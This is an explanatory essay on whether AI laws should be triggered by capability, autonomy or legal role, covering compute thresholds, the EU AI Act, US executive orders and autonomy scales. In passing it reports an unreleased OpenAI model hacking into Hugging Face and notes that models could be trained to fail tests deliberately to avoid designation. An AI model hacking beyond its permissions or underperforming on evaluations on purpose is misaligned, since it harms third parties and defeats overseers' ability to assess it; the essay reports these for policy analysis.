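# Should AI rules depend on capability, autonomy or legal role?

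## What a regulatory trigger is and how the three candidates differ

A regulatory trigger is the fact that brings an AI system, or the people behind it, under a legal rule. Every AI law needs a trigger because none applies to all software, and legislators have three main candidates. The first is capability, meaning what a system can do. The second is autonomy, meaning how far the system acts without a person's approval. The third is legal role, meaning the system's legal position when it decides about people, makes contracts or acts for a client. The choice matters because a strict rule can cover a program under one trigger but not under another.

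The trigger is only one part of a rule. Suppose a law requires any employer who uses software to rank job applicants to tell them so. The trigger is the ranking by software, the employer bears the duty, and the duty is to notify applicants. A legislature could keep that trigger but move the duty to the company that sold the software, or leave the employer responsible but require a test for bias instead of a notice. Lawyers call what a regulation covers its material scope and whom it covers its personal scope (Schuett 2019, *Defining the scope of AI regulations*). Arguments about AI rules often confuse these parts. For example, a firm that finds the paperwork for powerful models too burdensome objects to the duty, but may accept capability as the trigger.

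### Why lawmakers use proxies

Regulators want to reduce harm, but nobody can observe future harm, so they base rules on something they can measure instead. This substitute is called a proxy. A speed limit, for example, uses speed as a proxy for harm.

From 1995, Montana's basic speed rule set no numerical limit and required only a speed "no greater than is reasonable and proper" for the conditions. In March 1996 a patrolman ticketed Rudy Stanko for driving a nearly new sports car at 85 miles per hour, in daylight, on a dry road with almost no traffic. When Stanko's case reached the Montana Supreme Court, the judges asked the Attorney General what speed would have been lawful there. He could not name one, because it would depend on the conditions and ultimately on the officer. In *State of Montana v. Rudy Stanko* (1998), the court held the rule void for vagueness because drivers could not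 know what it forbade and some 190 officers each had to decide how fast was too fast. The legislature adopted numerical limits the following year, according to *Farewell to the Man Who Gave Montana a Speed Limit*, a piece by the local radio station KMPT.

A numerical limit can forbid harmless conduct and allow dangerous conduct. Driving at 66 mph in a 65 mph zone on an empty road endangers nobody, while driving at 50 in fog may kill. *Regulation by generalization*, by Schauer and Zeckhauser, argues that the law accepts such mismatches almost everywhere. Fifteen-year-olds may not drive, however responsible they are, and travellers must report carrying more than $10,000 in cash across the US border, although carrying it is no crime. Schauer and Zeckhauser defend such rules partly because people who know the limit can comply with it, even where it makes little sense in their own case. They concede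 that a proxy adds a second source of error. If the proof in each case is 99% certain, and 99% of the people who break the rule are doing the real wrong, the chance of punishing someone who has done nothing seriously wrong is almost 2%, not 1%. An AI trigger can go wrong in the same two ways, because a regulator may measure the proxy badly and the proxy may fit the harm badly.

A trigger fits badly if it is over-inclusive, covering harmless systems, or under-inclusive, missing harmful ones. In a market of 100 AI systems, 10 of them harmful, a trigger might cover 20 systems, including 6 of the harmful ones. It then misses 4 harmful systems and needlessly burdens the makers of 14 harmless ones. A looser trigger that covers 50 systems, including 9 of the harmful ones, misses only 1 harmful system but covers 41 harmless ones. Loosening the trigger therefore covers 3 more harmful systems but adds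 27 needless burdens. If the duty prevents the harm, the looser trigger is better whenever one missed harm is worse than nine needless burdens.

That ratio will differ greatly between a badly sorted playlist and a model that could help someone make a pathogen. Severe risks can therefore justify a wide trigger, within limits. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early proposal for governing the most powerful models, would restrict the legal definition to models that regulators have good reason to think are sufficiently dangerous. It also warns that regulators may stretch the definition over time.

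How well technical proxies can work for AI is disputed. One such proxy is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025) argue that a rule that applies only above a compute threshold could miss misinformation bots trained with little compute and cover climate models. They grant that a threshold is easy to verify and lets a regulator act before release. They recommend technical proxies only as a last resort, for risks that are severe, plausible and due to the technology itself, where rules about uses are impractical and the benefits outweigh the harm done.

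### Models, systems and the people around them

"AI" in a statute can mean either a model or a system. A model is the trained network, while a system is the product built around it, with its tools, permissions and safeguards. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, searched the academic and regulatory literature and found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms, but only 43 of "AI model" and related terms. They propose that a model consists of trained parameters and an architecture, and that a system adds other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), in force since August 2024, makes a similar distinction. Under its recital 97 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *AI Act Documents*), a model becomes a system only with further components, such as a user interface.

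The distinction between a model and the application built on it can determine who is prosecuted. In China, a court convicted the developers of an application called AlienChat of producing obscene material. According to Sun and colleagues, the court blamed the application's developers rather than the underlying model because the components around the model had led it to produce the material.

The distinction between a model and a system built on it affects the choice of trigger. A model has capabilities before anyone builds a product on it. Autonomy and legal role mostly come later, when someone grants the model permissions and decides what it will be used for. An agent, meaning an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools, involves both, since it usually contains a general-purpose model and has an interface. The European Commission says in its published answers to common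 questions that agents are not a separate legal category, because the EU AI Act's definitions of system and model already cover them.

Several parties are involved with any one system. The developer builds the model or the system, and the deployer uses it in its own activities. In the hiring example, one company may train a model, another may build the ranking product on top of it, and the employer deploys that product. The employer's recruiter is the user, and the applicant is the affected person, who may never see the software.

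The terms for these legal roles are not settled. In the European Commission's *Article 3*, an online copy of the Act's definitions, a "provider" is the developer that puts a system or model on the market under its own name, and a "deployer" is anyone who uses a system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) reserves "deployer" for a firm in the middle of the chain that adapts a model, and calls the bank or employer at the end a "user". Wang and colleagues point out that a firm's role can also change, because under the Act a deployer becomes a provider if it substantially modifies a system or changes its purpose.

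All of these parties are people or organisations. The Act defines both provider and deployer as "a natural or legal person, public authority, agency or other body", and no law of the EU, the UK or the United States makes an AI system a person that could owe a duty. A system therefore has a legal role only in the sense that it performs a function. If software decides a benefit claim, the public agency that runs it is responsible for the decision. In law, an agent is a person who acts for another, such as a broker, so an AI agent that does a broker's work is not a legal agent.

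### Capability, autonomy and legal role

Capability is what a model or system can do if someone tries to get it to, whether or not anyone actually uses it that way. A chatbot that refuses to help break into a server still has that capability if it could help competently once someone removed the refusals. Capability can't be observed directly, so rules based on it rely on proxies such as test scores or, in part of the AI Act, training compute.

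Autonomy is the degree to which a system chooses and carries out actions without a person approving them. Reed and colleagues call it full when an AI can both make decisions and carry them out without human approval. They also distinguish goal autonomy, the power to set the aim, from solution autonomy, the power to choose the means. On their account, an agent has only solution autonomy, and its user keeps the power to set the aim.

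The AI Act uses "autonomy" in a much weaker sense. Under the European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), a program has enough autonomy to count as AI if it produces an output that nobody exactly specified, even if a person types in the inputs. Nearly everything sold as AI meets this test, so it cannot separate risky systems from harmless ones. The guidelines later draw a more useful distinction between recommendations and decisions, which take effect automatically. A recruitment tool that suggests a candidate for a manager to consider has less autonomy than one that selects the candidate without a manager, even if both use the same model.

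Legal role is the function a system performs in a legal relationship, such as deciding a claim, forming a contract or managing a client's money. It depends more on how people use a system than on how they build it. Data protection regulators use a similar concept for decisions about people, "legal effect", which they define as any impact on someone's legal status or legal rights. Schuett borrows this definition but sorts triggers differently, by how a system is made, what people use it for and what it can do. Schuett classes both automated decision-making and the power to make decisions with legal effects as capabilities.

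One of Schuett's examples shows why the three triggers should be considered separately. It compares a virtual assistant that reminds you of your friends' birthdays with one that can buy products. Their risks differ, yet both could run on the same model, with the same ability. The buying assistant makes contracts, perhaps without asking you first, and testing the model alone would reveal neither fact.

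Four invented systems show how far the properties can separate.

| System | Capability | Autonomy | Legal role |
|---|---|---|---|
| A simple formula that stops benefit payments | Very low: it compares a few figures | High: payments stop without an official's approval | Decides about a person's public benefits |
| A very able model kept inside a laboratory | Very high | Low: researchers approve each step of every test | None |
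| A modest shopping program that buys unsupervised | Low | High: it picks the goods and pays | Makes contracts for its user |
| An able model that drafts letters a lawyer checks | High | Low: the lawyer approves and sends each letter | Supports a lawyer's service to a client, but decides and signs nothing |

A capability trigger covers the laboratory model and the letter-drafter but misses the formula and the shopping program, the two systems most likely to cost somebody money in the near term. An autonomy trigger covers the formula and the shopping program but misses the other two. A legal-role trigger also covers the formula and the shopping program, and perhaps the letter-drafter, depending on whether help with a regulated service counts as a role. It leaves out the laboratory model, whose abilities may be the most dangerous of any system in the table. The autonomy and legal-role triggers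 can also give different results. A program that plays games against itself acts without approval but has no legal role, and game-playing systems are one of Schuett's standard examples of AI that needs no regulation.

Another difficulty is that the benefit formula may not count as AI. *Recital 12*, one of the Act's explanatory passages, excludes software that only executes rules written entirely by people. The European Commission's guidelines likewise exclude programs that follow fixed rules set by people, with no learning, reasoning or modelling. These exclusions don't help a claimant who has lost the rent money. A legal-role trigger covers the formula only if the law doesn't first require the software to qualify as AI.

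### Timing and avoidance

A trigger can pick out the right system and still take effect too late. The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a system or model reaches the market or enters service, although it does cover testing in real-world conditions. Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces the wording from the consolidated text of July 2026. The delay matters little for a hiring tool, which cannot reject anyone until an employer uses it. But a thief could copy a model from the laboratory before release, and a rule that applies only from release would then come too late to prevent the damage.

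Firms also redesign their products to avoid triggers. Wang and colleagues give the example of EU legislation on genetically modified crops, which targeted one technique, recombinant DNA. Seed producers turned to mutagenesis, which uses chemicals or radiation to cause random genetic changes. The resulting crops fall outside the restriction, though they may pose comparable or greater risks. Similarly, an AI developer could keep a model's training compute just below a limit, a deployer could pay a clerk to click "approve" on every output, or a vendor could relabel its decisions as recommendations.

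Capability, autonomy and legal role can therefore be judged as triggers by whether each picks out the right systems, does so early enough for the duty to help, and is hard for firms to avoid. A trigger may meet these tests for some harms but not others.

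## The case for capability: rules based on training compute and test scores

The case for a capability trigger is mainly about timing. A rule on hiring software can wait until an employer uses it, but people who favour capability triggers think that some other harms allow no such wait. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some harms, such as an engineered epidemic or a successful attack on a national power grid, are too large for the law to wait for them and compensate the victims afterwards.
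2. Only very able models could cause such harms or give a person much help in causing them.
3. A model has its abilities once its developer has trained it, before anyone chooses a use for it.
4. So a rule against these harms must attach to the model itself, before release.

The limits of ordinary liability law support the claim about waiting. The prospect of paying damages makes a firm careful, but only up to the amount it can pay. A company worth $2 billion whose model helps cause $2 trillion of damage can cover at most a thousandth of that, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it far too little reason to be careful.

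*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defends compute thresholds, which earlier papers had proposed and US and EU rules had already adopted. It gives two reasons why more capable models pose larger risks. First, many abilities, such as finding flaws in software, can be used for both good and harm. Second, people use more capable models more widely and rely on them more, so a failure does more damage. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that more capable models may also fail less often, and say that nobody has the data to tell which effect is larger.

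The claim that only very able models can do such damage is easier to dispute. Heim and Koessler concede that some models trained with little compute could pose significant risks. They also say that risk depends heavily on things outside the model, including how many people want to misuse it and how well society can absorb an attack. If hospitals and banks repair their software before criminals can exploit it, the same hacking ability does less harm. High ability is therefore at most one condition for these harms, and a regulator can't tell how dangerous a model is from its abilities alone.

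Events in 2026 support the claim that a model's abilities come before its uses. In July, OpenAI confirmed that its models had hacked into another company, Hugging Face (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that an unreleased model was involved. No customer had yet chosen a use for that model, and a rule that applied only from release would have come too late. But a model doesn't gain all its abilities at once. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that fine-tuning (further training on narrower data) and similar improvements can add as much ability as multiplying training compute by 5 to 20.

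The conclusion is also limited to the very large harms in the first premise. Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds, but they think that most AI rules should not depend on compute at all. They would handle bias in hiring, education and public services mainly through rules on those applications, apply copyright and privacy rules to every general-purpose model, and leave tort and criminal law as they are.

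### Why regulators count operations

Ideally, a capability trigger would measure dangerous ability directly, but a regulator can test a model only after it exists. Good tests are also slow and expensive, and a developer might lower a model's score on one test without making the model much less capable. Heim and Koessler therefore propose starting with training compute, which a developer can estimate before training begins.

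Training compute is a total, not a speed. Heim and Koessler give the example of one Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second. In a week at full speed it performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations. For a language model, engineers usually estimate the total with a simple formula:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. The computer multiplies by the parameter and adds the result, which takes two operations, then works backwards to find how the parameter should change, which takes about four more. The formula suits "dense" models, which use every parameter to process every token. For models that use only some of their parameters for each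 token, N counts only those.

Take a dense model with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens of training data:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is nearly four times the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 and a little over a third of the usual American threshold of 10^26. A single A100 running at full speed would take about 200,000 weeks to do that much computation, and 20,000 of them would take ten weeks. Training takes longer in practice because chips rarely run at full speed.

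The same formula shows why a developer can't easily dodge the rule. To keep this model under 10^25, its developer would have to cut the training data from 15.6 trillion tokens to about 4.1 trillion, which would make the model worse. Heim and Koessler argue more generally that, with the same methods, less compute means less ability and so less risk. Better methods weaken this link because they let a later developer reach the same ability with less compute. Heim and Koessler call this natural progress rather than evasion. The distinction matters for assigning blame, but either way a dangerous model could end up below the threshold.

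Compute has two other practical advantages. A cloud company can confirm how much computing a customer used without seeing the customer's data or the model's design. Cost also rises with compute, so a high threshold spares small firms. At 2024 rental prices, Heim and Koessler estimate that a training run of 10^25 operations costs about $7 million and one of 10^26 about $70 million, not counting staff or earlier experiments. But a fixed threshold will protect small firms less over time, because Heim and Koessler cite a finding that the amount of computing a dollar buys on AI chips doubles about every 2.1 years. At that rate, a run of 10^26 operations would cost about $7 million by around 2031.

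The weakness of compute as a basis for rules is that it is only indirectly linked to harm. More compute tends to reduce a model's loss (its error in predicting data), and researchers call the measured relationships "scaling laws". Lower loss tends to go with more ability, and more ability with more risk. None of these three correlations is perfect, and the errors accumulate. If each correlation had a strength of 0.9, which would be very high, and the errors at each step were independent, compute would correlate with risk at 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73. The real figures may be much lower, and evidence is needed to show whether compute and test scores track dangerous ability at all well.

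Heim and Koessler propose using training compute as an "initial filter". When a model crosses the threshold, its developer first takes on light duties, which are to notify the regulator, test the model and assess the risks. The test results then determine which more burdensome safeguards the developer must adopt. Their general rule is that the more accurate a proxy is, the heavier the duties it can trigger. Other regulators work this way too. The US Environmental Protection Agency, for example, carries out a full ecological assessment only if a contaminant exceeds a set concentration. This design makes it tolerable for the threshold to catch some harmless models, because their developers face some paperwork and testing rather than a ban.

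Regulators must also decide which computing counts toward a threshold. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the large first run, because later training usually added about 1% to the total and at most about 14% for large models. Those figures date from 2024, and developers have since put much more compute into later training. Recital 111 of the AI Act instead counts all computing meant to improve the model before deployment, including the computing used to generate artificial training data.

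### Compute thresholds in European and American law

| Rule | Threshold | Does the 405-billion-parameter model cross it? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Yes, but its developer can contest the result |
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | No |
| California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 | 10^26 | No |

The AI Act defines its most heavily regulated models by their capabilities or impact rather than by compute. Under Article 51(1), a general-purpose model counts as posing systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risk from the most capable models, if it has "high-impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models.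 For the second route, the Commission uses the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the number of users.

Under Article 51(2), regulators must presume that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP of compute. Article 52(1) requires the developer of the 405-billion-parameter model to notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks at most, once the model crosses the threshold or the developer knows that it will. Under Article 52(2), the developer can argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite its compute. If the argument fails, Article 55 requires the developer to evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft.

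A developer whose model used a great deal of compute to little effect can contest the presumption, which reduces over-inclusion. The Commission can also designate a very able model built with less than 10^25 FLOP, which reduces under-inclusion. Both corrections take time and judgement, so the compute threshold will settle most cases.

The fixed number fits awkwardly with the definition behind it. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute grows about fourfold a year. At that rate, the largest training runs grow tenfold in about 20 months, so a threshold set at the level of the leading models will soon cover models far behind them. In July 2024, they counted one model available in the EU, Inflection-2, that had officially passed 10^25, and perhaps a handful of others that probably had. They read Article 3(64) as referring to whichever models lead at the time, which implies that the Commission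 should keep raising the threshold. Article 51 lets it do so through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation.

On that reading, a model that can help somebody make a pathogen may lose its high-impact status when a better model appears, because it no longer matches "the most advanced" models, even though it can still give the same help. A definition relative to other models identifies the newest abilities, which nobody understands well yet, rather than a fixed level of danger. Heim and Koessler suggest that regulators might lower the compute threshold as better methods give small training runs more ability, or raise it once experience shows that models just above it are harmless.

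President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, set its general threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. No model had officially reached that figure by July 2024, so the order targeted future models. Developers had to tell the government about planned or current training runs above the threshold, describe how they protected the trained parameters from theft, and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harm. The order did not require developers to run these tests or adopt these protections, though Heim and Koessler note that a developer with nothing to report would have looked irresponsible.

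The case for using compute depends on the field. The order sets a lower threshold, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. At Heim and Koessler's prices, a run of that size would cost about $70,000, which many university laboratories could afford, so the threshold would no longer single out rich companies. Heim and Koessler doubt that a compute threshold would work for specialised biological tools, such as programs that predict the shapes of proteins, because data quality matters much more for these tools and researchers have not established scaling laws for them as firmly. So compute may work best for general-purpose models and worst in one of the fields where people most fear a catastrophe.

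President Trump revoked Order 14110 in January 2025, but state legislatures kept its general threshold of 10^26 operations. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model (a general-purpose model that others can build on) that was trained, or is being trained, with more than that amount of compute. Like the AI Act, SB 53 counts later training as well as the first run, and it reserves its heaviest duties for developers with large revenues. New York's RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026, and Illinois's SB 315 use the same threshold. Because SB 53 covers models still in training, its definition can apply before release, as the argument from capability requires.

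OpenAI, one of the companies that these laws regulate, wants to extend them. Its policy blueprint, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, proposes a national framework based on the "emerging consensus" in state laws, with a stronger federal testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), to evaluate the leading models. That would come close to Heim and Koessler's design, in which compute selects the models and testing then determines what they can do. Support from a regulated company suggests that the duties are bearable, but it is weaker evidence that they are sufficient. OpenAI would also benefit in another way because, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) explains, the federal law would preempt state laws, so the company would no longer face different rules in each state.

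### Executive Order 14409 and its secret threshold

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, had exceptional abilities in cybersecurity, including hacking. President Trump responded on 2 June by signing Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The order is closer to a pure capability trigger than any compute threshold is. Under section 3, whether the order covers a model depends on how well the model performs in tests of "advanced cyber capabilities", regardless of the size of its training run or its intended use.

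Section 3(a) requires the Treasury, the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security to create a classified benchmarking process and determine the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency for electronic spying and code-breaking, makes the determination after consulting other officials. Under section 3(b), developers can ask whether a model still in development would qualify. They can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other "trusted partners", and help to choose those partners. The 30 days run before this early release, although some press reports suggest they run before the public launch. All of this is voluntary, and under section 3(c) nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence or permit.

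Early access makes sense given Heim and Koessler's point that risk depends on defenders as well as models. The order's aim is for trusted partners to use covered models to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. If a model can find flaws in a power company's software, the company would benefit from finding and repairing them before attackers get the same model.

The agencies finished a framework for this process in August, but the White House did not publish it, so outsiders know its scope only from leaks. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), several people briefed on the framework said that a covered model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. The developer of a closed-source model keeps its trained parameters private, whereas anyone can download an open-weight model. If the reports are right, the government has added a condition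 unrelated to capability, and of two models with the same hacking skill, one could be covered and the other not. The "state-of-the-art" condition also has the same problem as the EU's definition, since a model can lose that status without becoming less dangerous.

The exclusion leaves out the open models of Chinese companies such as Moonshot and Alibaba, which Nolan describes as the ones that worry Washington most. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer says that the framework was never the right tool for those models. A voluntary American review does have little influence over a laboratory in China. But this reasoning doesn't apply to American developers of open models, who could submit a model before release if the framework allowed it. Nolan found that these developers were unsure whether it did.

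Timing is another weakness. Officials reportedly told companies to submit models as close to launch as possible. A developer may have used such a model inside the company for months by then, and the Hugging Face attack shows what can happen in that time. The America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, has proposed keeping the capability trigger but requiring disclosure at any stage of development. The rule would cover any system at or above the state of the art, as the order's classified benchmarking defines it. Of the proposals made since the order, this one follows most closely from the premise that a model has its abilities before anyone uses them.

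People disagree about how voluntary the scheme is. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, and said that the government had asked it to. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps together amount to licensing, because every developer now knows what may follow a refusal. The think tank, which generally opposes the administration, grants that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but objects that Congress set no rules and courts have no clear way to review the decisions. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, argues that the administration could not lawfully have imposed mandatory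 licensing through this order, which invokes no statute that would allow it. The export controls show, however, that the government didn't need the order to keep a model off the market.

The scheme's secrecy matters more the closer it comes to licensing. Montana's speed rule failed because drivers could not know what it forbade. Under this scheme, a developer can at least ask whether its model is covered, and it breaks no law by not taking part. But Wilson Sonsini, a law firm that advises technology companies, points out that the order does not define "advanced cyber capabilities", sets no deadline for an answer and provides for sharing assessments only "as appropriate". A developer that disagrees with a designation therefore has little basis for challenging it.

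There are good reasons to keep the tests themselves secret. If the NSA published its questions, developers could train models to answer them, or to fail them deliberately and avoid designation. Some tests may rely on real flaws in software that people still use, and publishing them would reveal those flaws to attackers. Even the passing score could show a foreign government which kinds of attack the NSA considers difficult or dangerous.

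These reasons don't apply to the framework, which covers matters such as confidentiality, intellectual property and the choice of trusted partners. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) notes that the order classifies the benchmarking and the threshold, but not the framework. An official told Axios that the administration had no need to "broadcast" a document "to everyone" merely because it was unclassified, which doesn't explain why the framework was withheld. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by Forlini, called the decision "baffling". The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It was also unpublished on 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) said that the public could not tell, among other things, which models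 it covers.

Secrecy also affects competition. Large companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented on a draft, and several firms saw the finished framework at a White House meeting, but most of the industry did not. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that a coalition from the left and the right wants the framework published, and that the preview largely left out open-source developers. A small firm can't plan for the threshold if it can't find out where it is. Compute thresholds avoid this problem because any firm can estimate its training compute with the formula 6ND.

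The other main criticism, made in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), is that the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges whether a model meets it, so nobody outside can catch mistakes. The order's wording is less clear. Three departments share the work on the benchmark, and the sentence that gives "such a determination" to the director could refer to the threshold, the designation of each model, or both. Even on the narrower readings, the order provides for no outside check. Public information from elsewhere in government has also shrunk. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays a Wall Street Journal report that officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the order.

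The Federation proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, to assess the evaluation standards. The agencies would keep the final decision, and the NSA would not have to publish its tests. These centres already have secure facilities and experience with classified work, and they take no money from the developers whose models they would assess. The proposal answers the best argument for secrecy, because people with security clearances could find errors in a test that the public never sees. It does less to make the assessors independent of the government, because the centres it names already work for the agencies that run the benchmark, and the Department of War, which includes the NSA, would choose which of them to use.

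## The case for autonomy: rules based on how far a system acts without human approval

A capability trigger misses the simple formula that stops benefit payments without an official's approval. People who favour an autonomy trigger reason from cases like this:

1. A mistake does its damage when someone or something carries it out.
2. If a person must approve an action first, that person may notice the mistake and stop it.
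3. A system that needs less approval therefore gives people fewer chances to stop its mistakes.
4. So the law should demand more care as approval disappears, whatever the model's general ability.

Suppose a program makes 10,000 payments a year, 1% of them go to the wrong person, and each error costs $200. If nobody checks the payments, the firm loses $20,000. If a clerk must approve each payment and catches 80% of the errors, the firm loses $4,000. But it would also lose $4,000 with no clerk and a better model that sends only 0.2% of payments to the wrong person. The argument therefore holds for one system under different permissions, but it doesn't show that the more autonomous of two different systems is more dangerous. It also depends on the clerk catching 80% of the errors, and people dispute how often human approval works that well.

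The damage also depends on whether anyone can undo the action. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a framework from engineers at ExxonMobil, compares a coding agent that saves changes to a shared code repository with an agent that sends commands to a chemical plant. Human approval matters much more for the plant, because a programmer can restore the old code but nobody can reverse a chemical reaction that has gone wrong.

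The argument's best-known defenders, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), oppose developing fully autonomous agents at all. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, they conclude that risks to people grow as users cede control. They collected claims about agents from product pages, industry surveys, news reports and research, sorted them under 14 values such as privacy, accuracy and safety, and judged how autonomy affects each value. They found that risks to safety, security and privacy rise with autonomy, but so do some benefits, such as how much an agent can help. This method identifies how harm could happen but doesn't measure how often it happens at each level of autonomy, so regulators can't use it to work out how much risk each increase in autonomy adds.

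Mitchell and colleagues also cite a nuclear false alarm. In 1980, US computers wrongly reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and discovered the error. The case supports keeping a person between a computer's output and an irreversible action. But those people could check one warning system against another, which an official who sees only a program's recommendation can't do.

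Others treat the lack of human approval as only one source of danger. In *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023) list four characteristics that make a system more agentic, especially in combination: people tell it what to achieve but not how, it affects the world without a person in between, it acts as if pursuing a measurable objective, and it makes decisions that build on one another over a long period. Autonomy corresponds mostly to the second. Chan and colleagues point out that many factory robots are highly autonomous, yet work only inside the factory and affect only the product they are making. A rule that applied whenever nobody approves each action would cover all of these robots.

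Requiring approval also does little against a user who wants the harm. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), Feng, McDonald and Zhang discuss company safety policies that treat an AI system's ability to earn money without help as a warning sign. An agent that needs a user's approval might not trigger that warning, and so might look safer. But Feng and colleagues note that if the user will approve whatever it proposes, it poses similar risks to an agent that needs no approval. A fraudster will approve every fraudulent message, so the argument for rules based on autonomy applies much better to accidents than to deliberate misuse.

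### What a person has to approve

A person can approve a goal without approving the steps towards it. A business that tells an agent to collect its unpaid bills has chosen the goal, but the agent chooses whether to send a reminder, offer a discount or threaten to sue. Reed and colleagues describe this as the split between goal autonomy and solution autonomy. They warn that an agent may recruit untrustworthy software agents as assistants, or put its user's aims ahead of the interests of the user's customers. They consider agents less predictable than employees, partly because an agent may confuse correlation with cause and accept risks that its user would refuse.

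If a law asked only whether a person had set the goal, nearly every agent would count as under human control. The law needs to ask who approves the actions. Feng and colleagues come close to this by defining autonomy as how far a developer designs an agent to operate without its user's involvement. Their five levels describe the user's part:

| Level | User's role | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
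| 1 | Operator | Plans the work and calls on the agent for help |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives feedback and preferences while the agent leads |
| 4 | Approver | Clears obstacles and signs off consequential actions |
| 5 | Observer | Watches, with only an emergency off-switch |

A legislature could not copy this table unchanged, because Feng and colleagues allow the "user" to be another AI agent. A chain of programs that approve one another's actions could then count as closely supervised with no person involved. A statute would have to specify human approval.

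Other autonomy scales measure different things. Mitchell and colleagues define a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run its own code beyond limits that people set in advance. A shopping program that pays without asking, but uses only the tools its developer supplied, falls one level short, so a ban on full autonomy in their sense would not cover it. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (2025) compares several scales. At level 4, a car can handle its own failures, a medical robot makes decisions under human oversight, and an AI system on a scale of oversight acts first and informs a person afterwards. On a scale based on task length, level 4 means completing work that takes a day. A law that referred to "level 4 autonomy" would mean very little unless it specified the scale.

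Osmond and Jego (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, reject levels entirely. They examined eleven definitions and frameworks, mostly from governments and international bodies, and concluded that regulators mistake a difference in design for a difference in degree. A plain chatbot produces an answer and stops. An agent runs in a loop. The model writes text, and the surrounding software treats part of that text as a command, carries it out with a tool such as a database, and returns the result to the model, which then writes more text. This repeats until some condition ends it. On this view, even an enormous model has no agency if it only writes text, while a small, old model has a great deal if it runs in a loop with permission to change a database.

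This account has a practical advantage, because an auditor can check the code for the loop and the permissions. But autonomy is still a matter of degree. Osmond and Jego describe it as the absence of a human confirmation step between the model's text and the command, and a deployer can require confirmation only for payments above $100, or for payments but not emails. The loop is also a poor trigger by itself, because it would bring in a research assistant that only searches a library catalogue and leave out the benefit formula, which has no loop and no language model. The loop helps to identify agents, but a rule about risk must also depend on which actions happen without approval.

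### Ability and permission

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, publishes "time horizons" for leading models. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which METR predicts that the model will succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the figure measures the difficulty of the task rather than how long an agent can act autonomously, although people often read it as a measure of autonomy. Agents usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster than the expert.

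A model that can complete a 16-hour programming task may need permission before every command, while the benefit formula, which could not complete a one-minute programming task, can stop payments all night without approval. A long horizon also doesn't show that a firm should remove approval. In a note from METR (2026), one of the original study's main authors points out that some tasks need a success rate of at least 98% before they are worth automating. A 50% horizon is the task length at which the model fails half the time.

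Measures other than time horizons also confuse autonomy with capability. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), most evaluations of agents' autonomy rely on capability benchmarks. One scale for agents, in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), starts with systems that can do a single automated task and moves up to systems that can do a range of them. A system could move up by learning new skills even if a person still approved everything it did.

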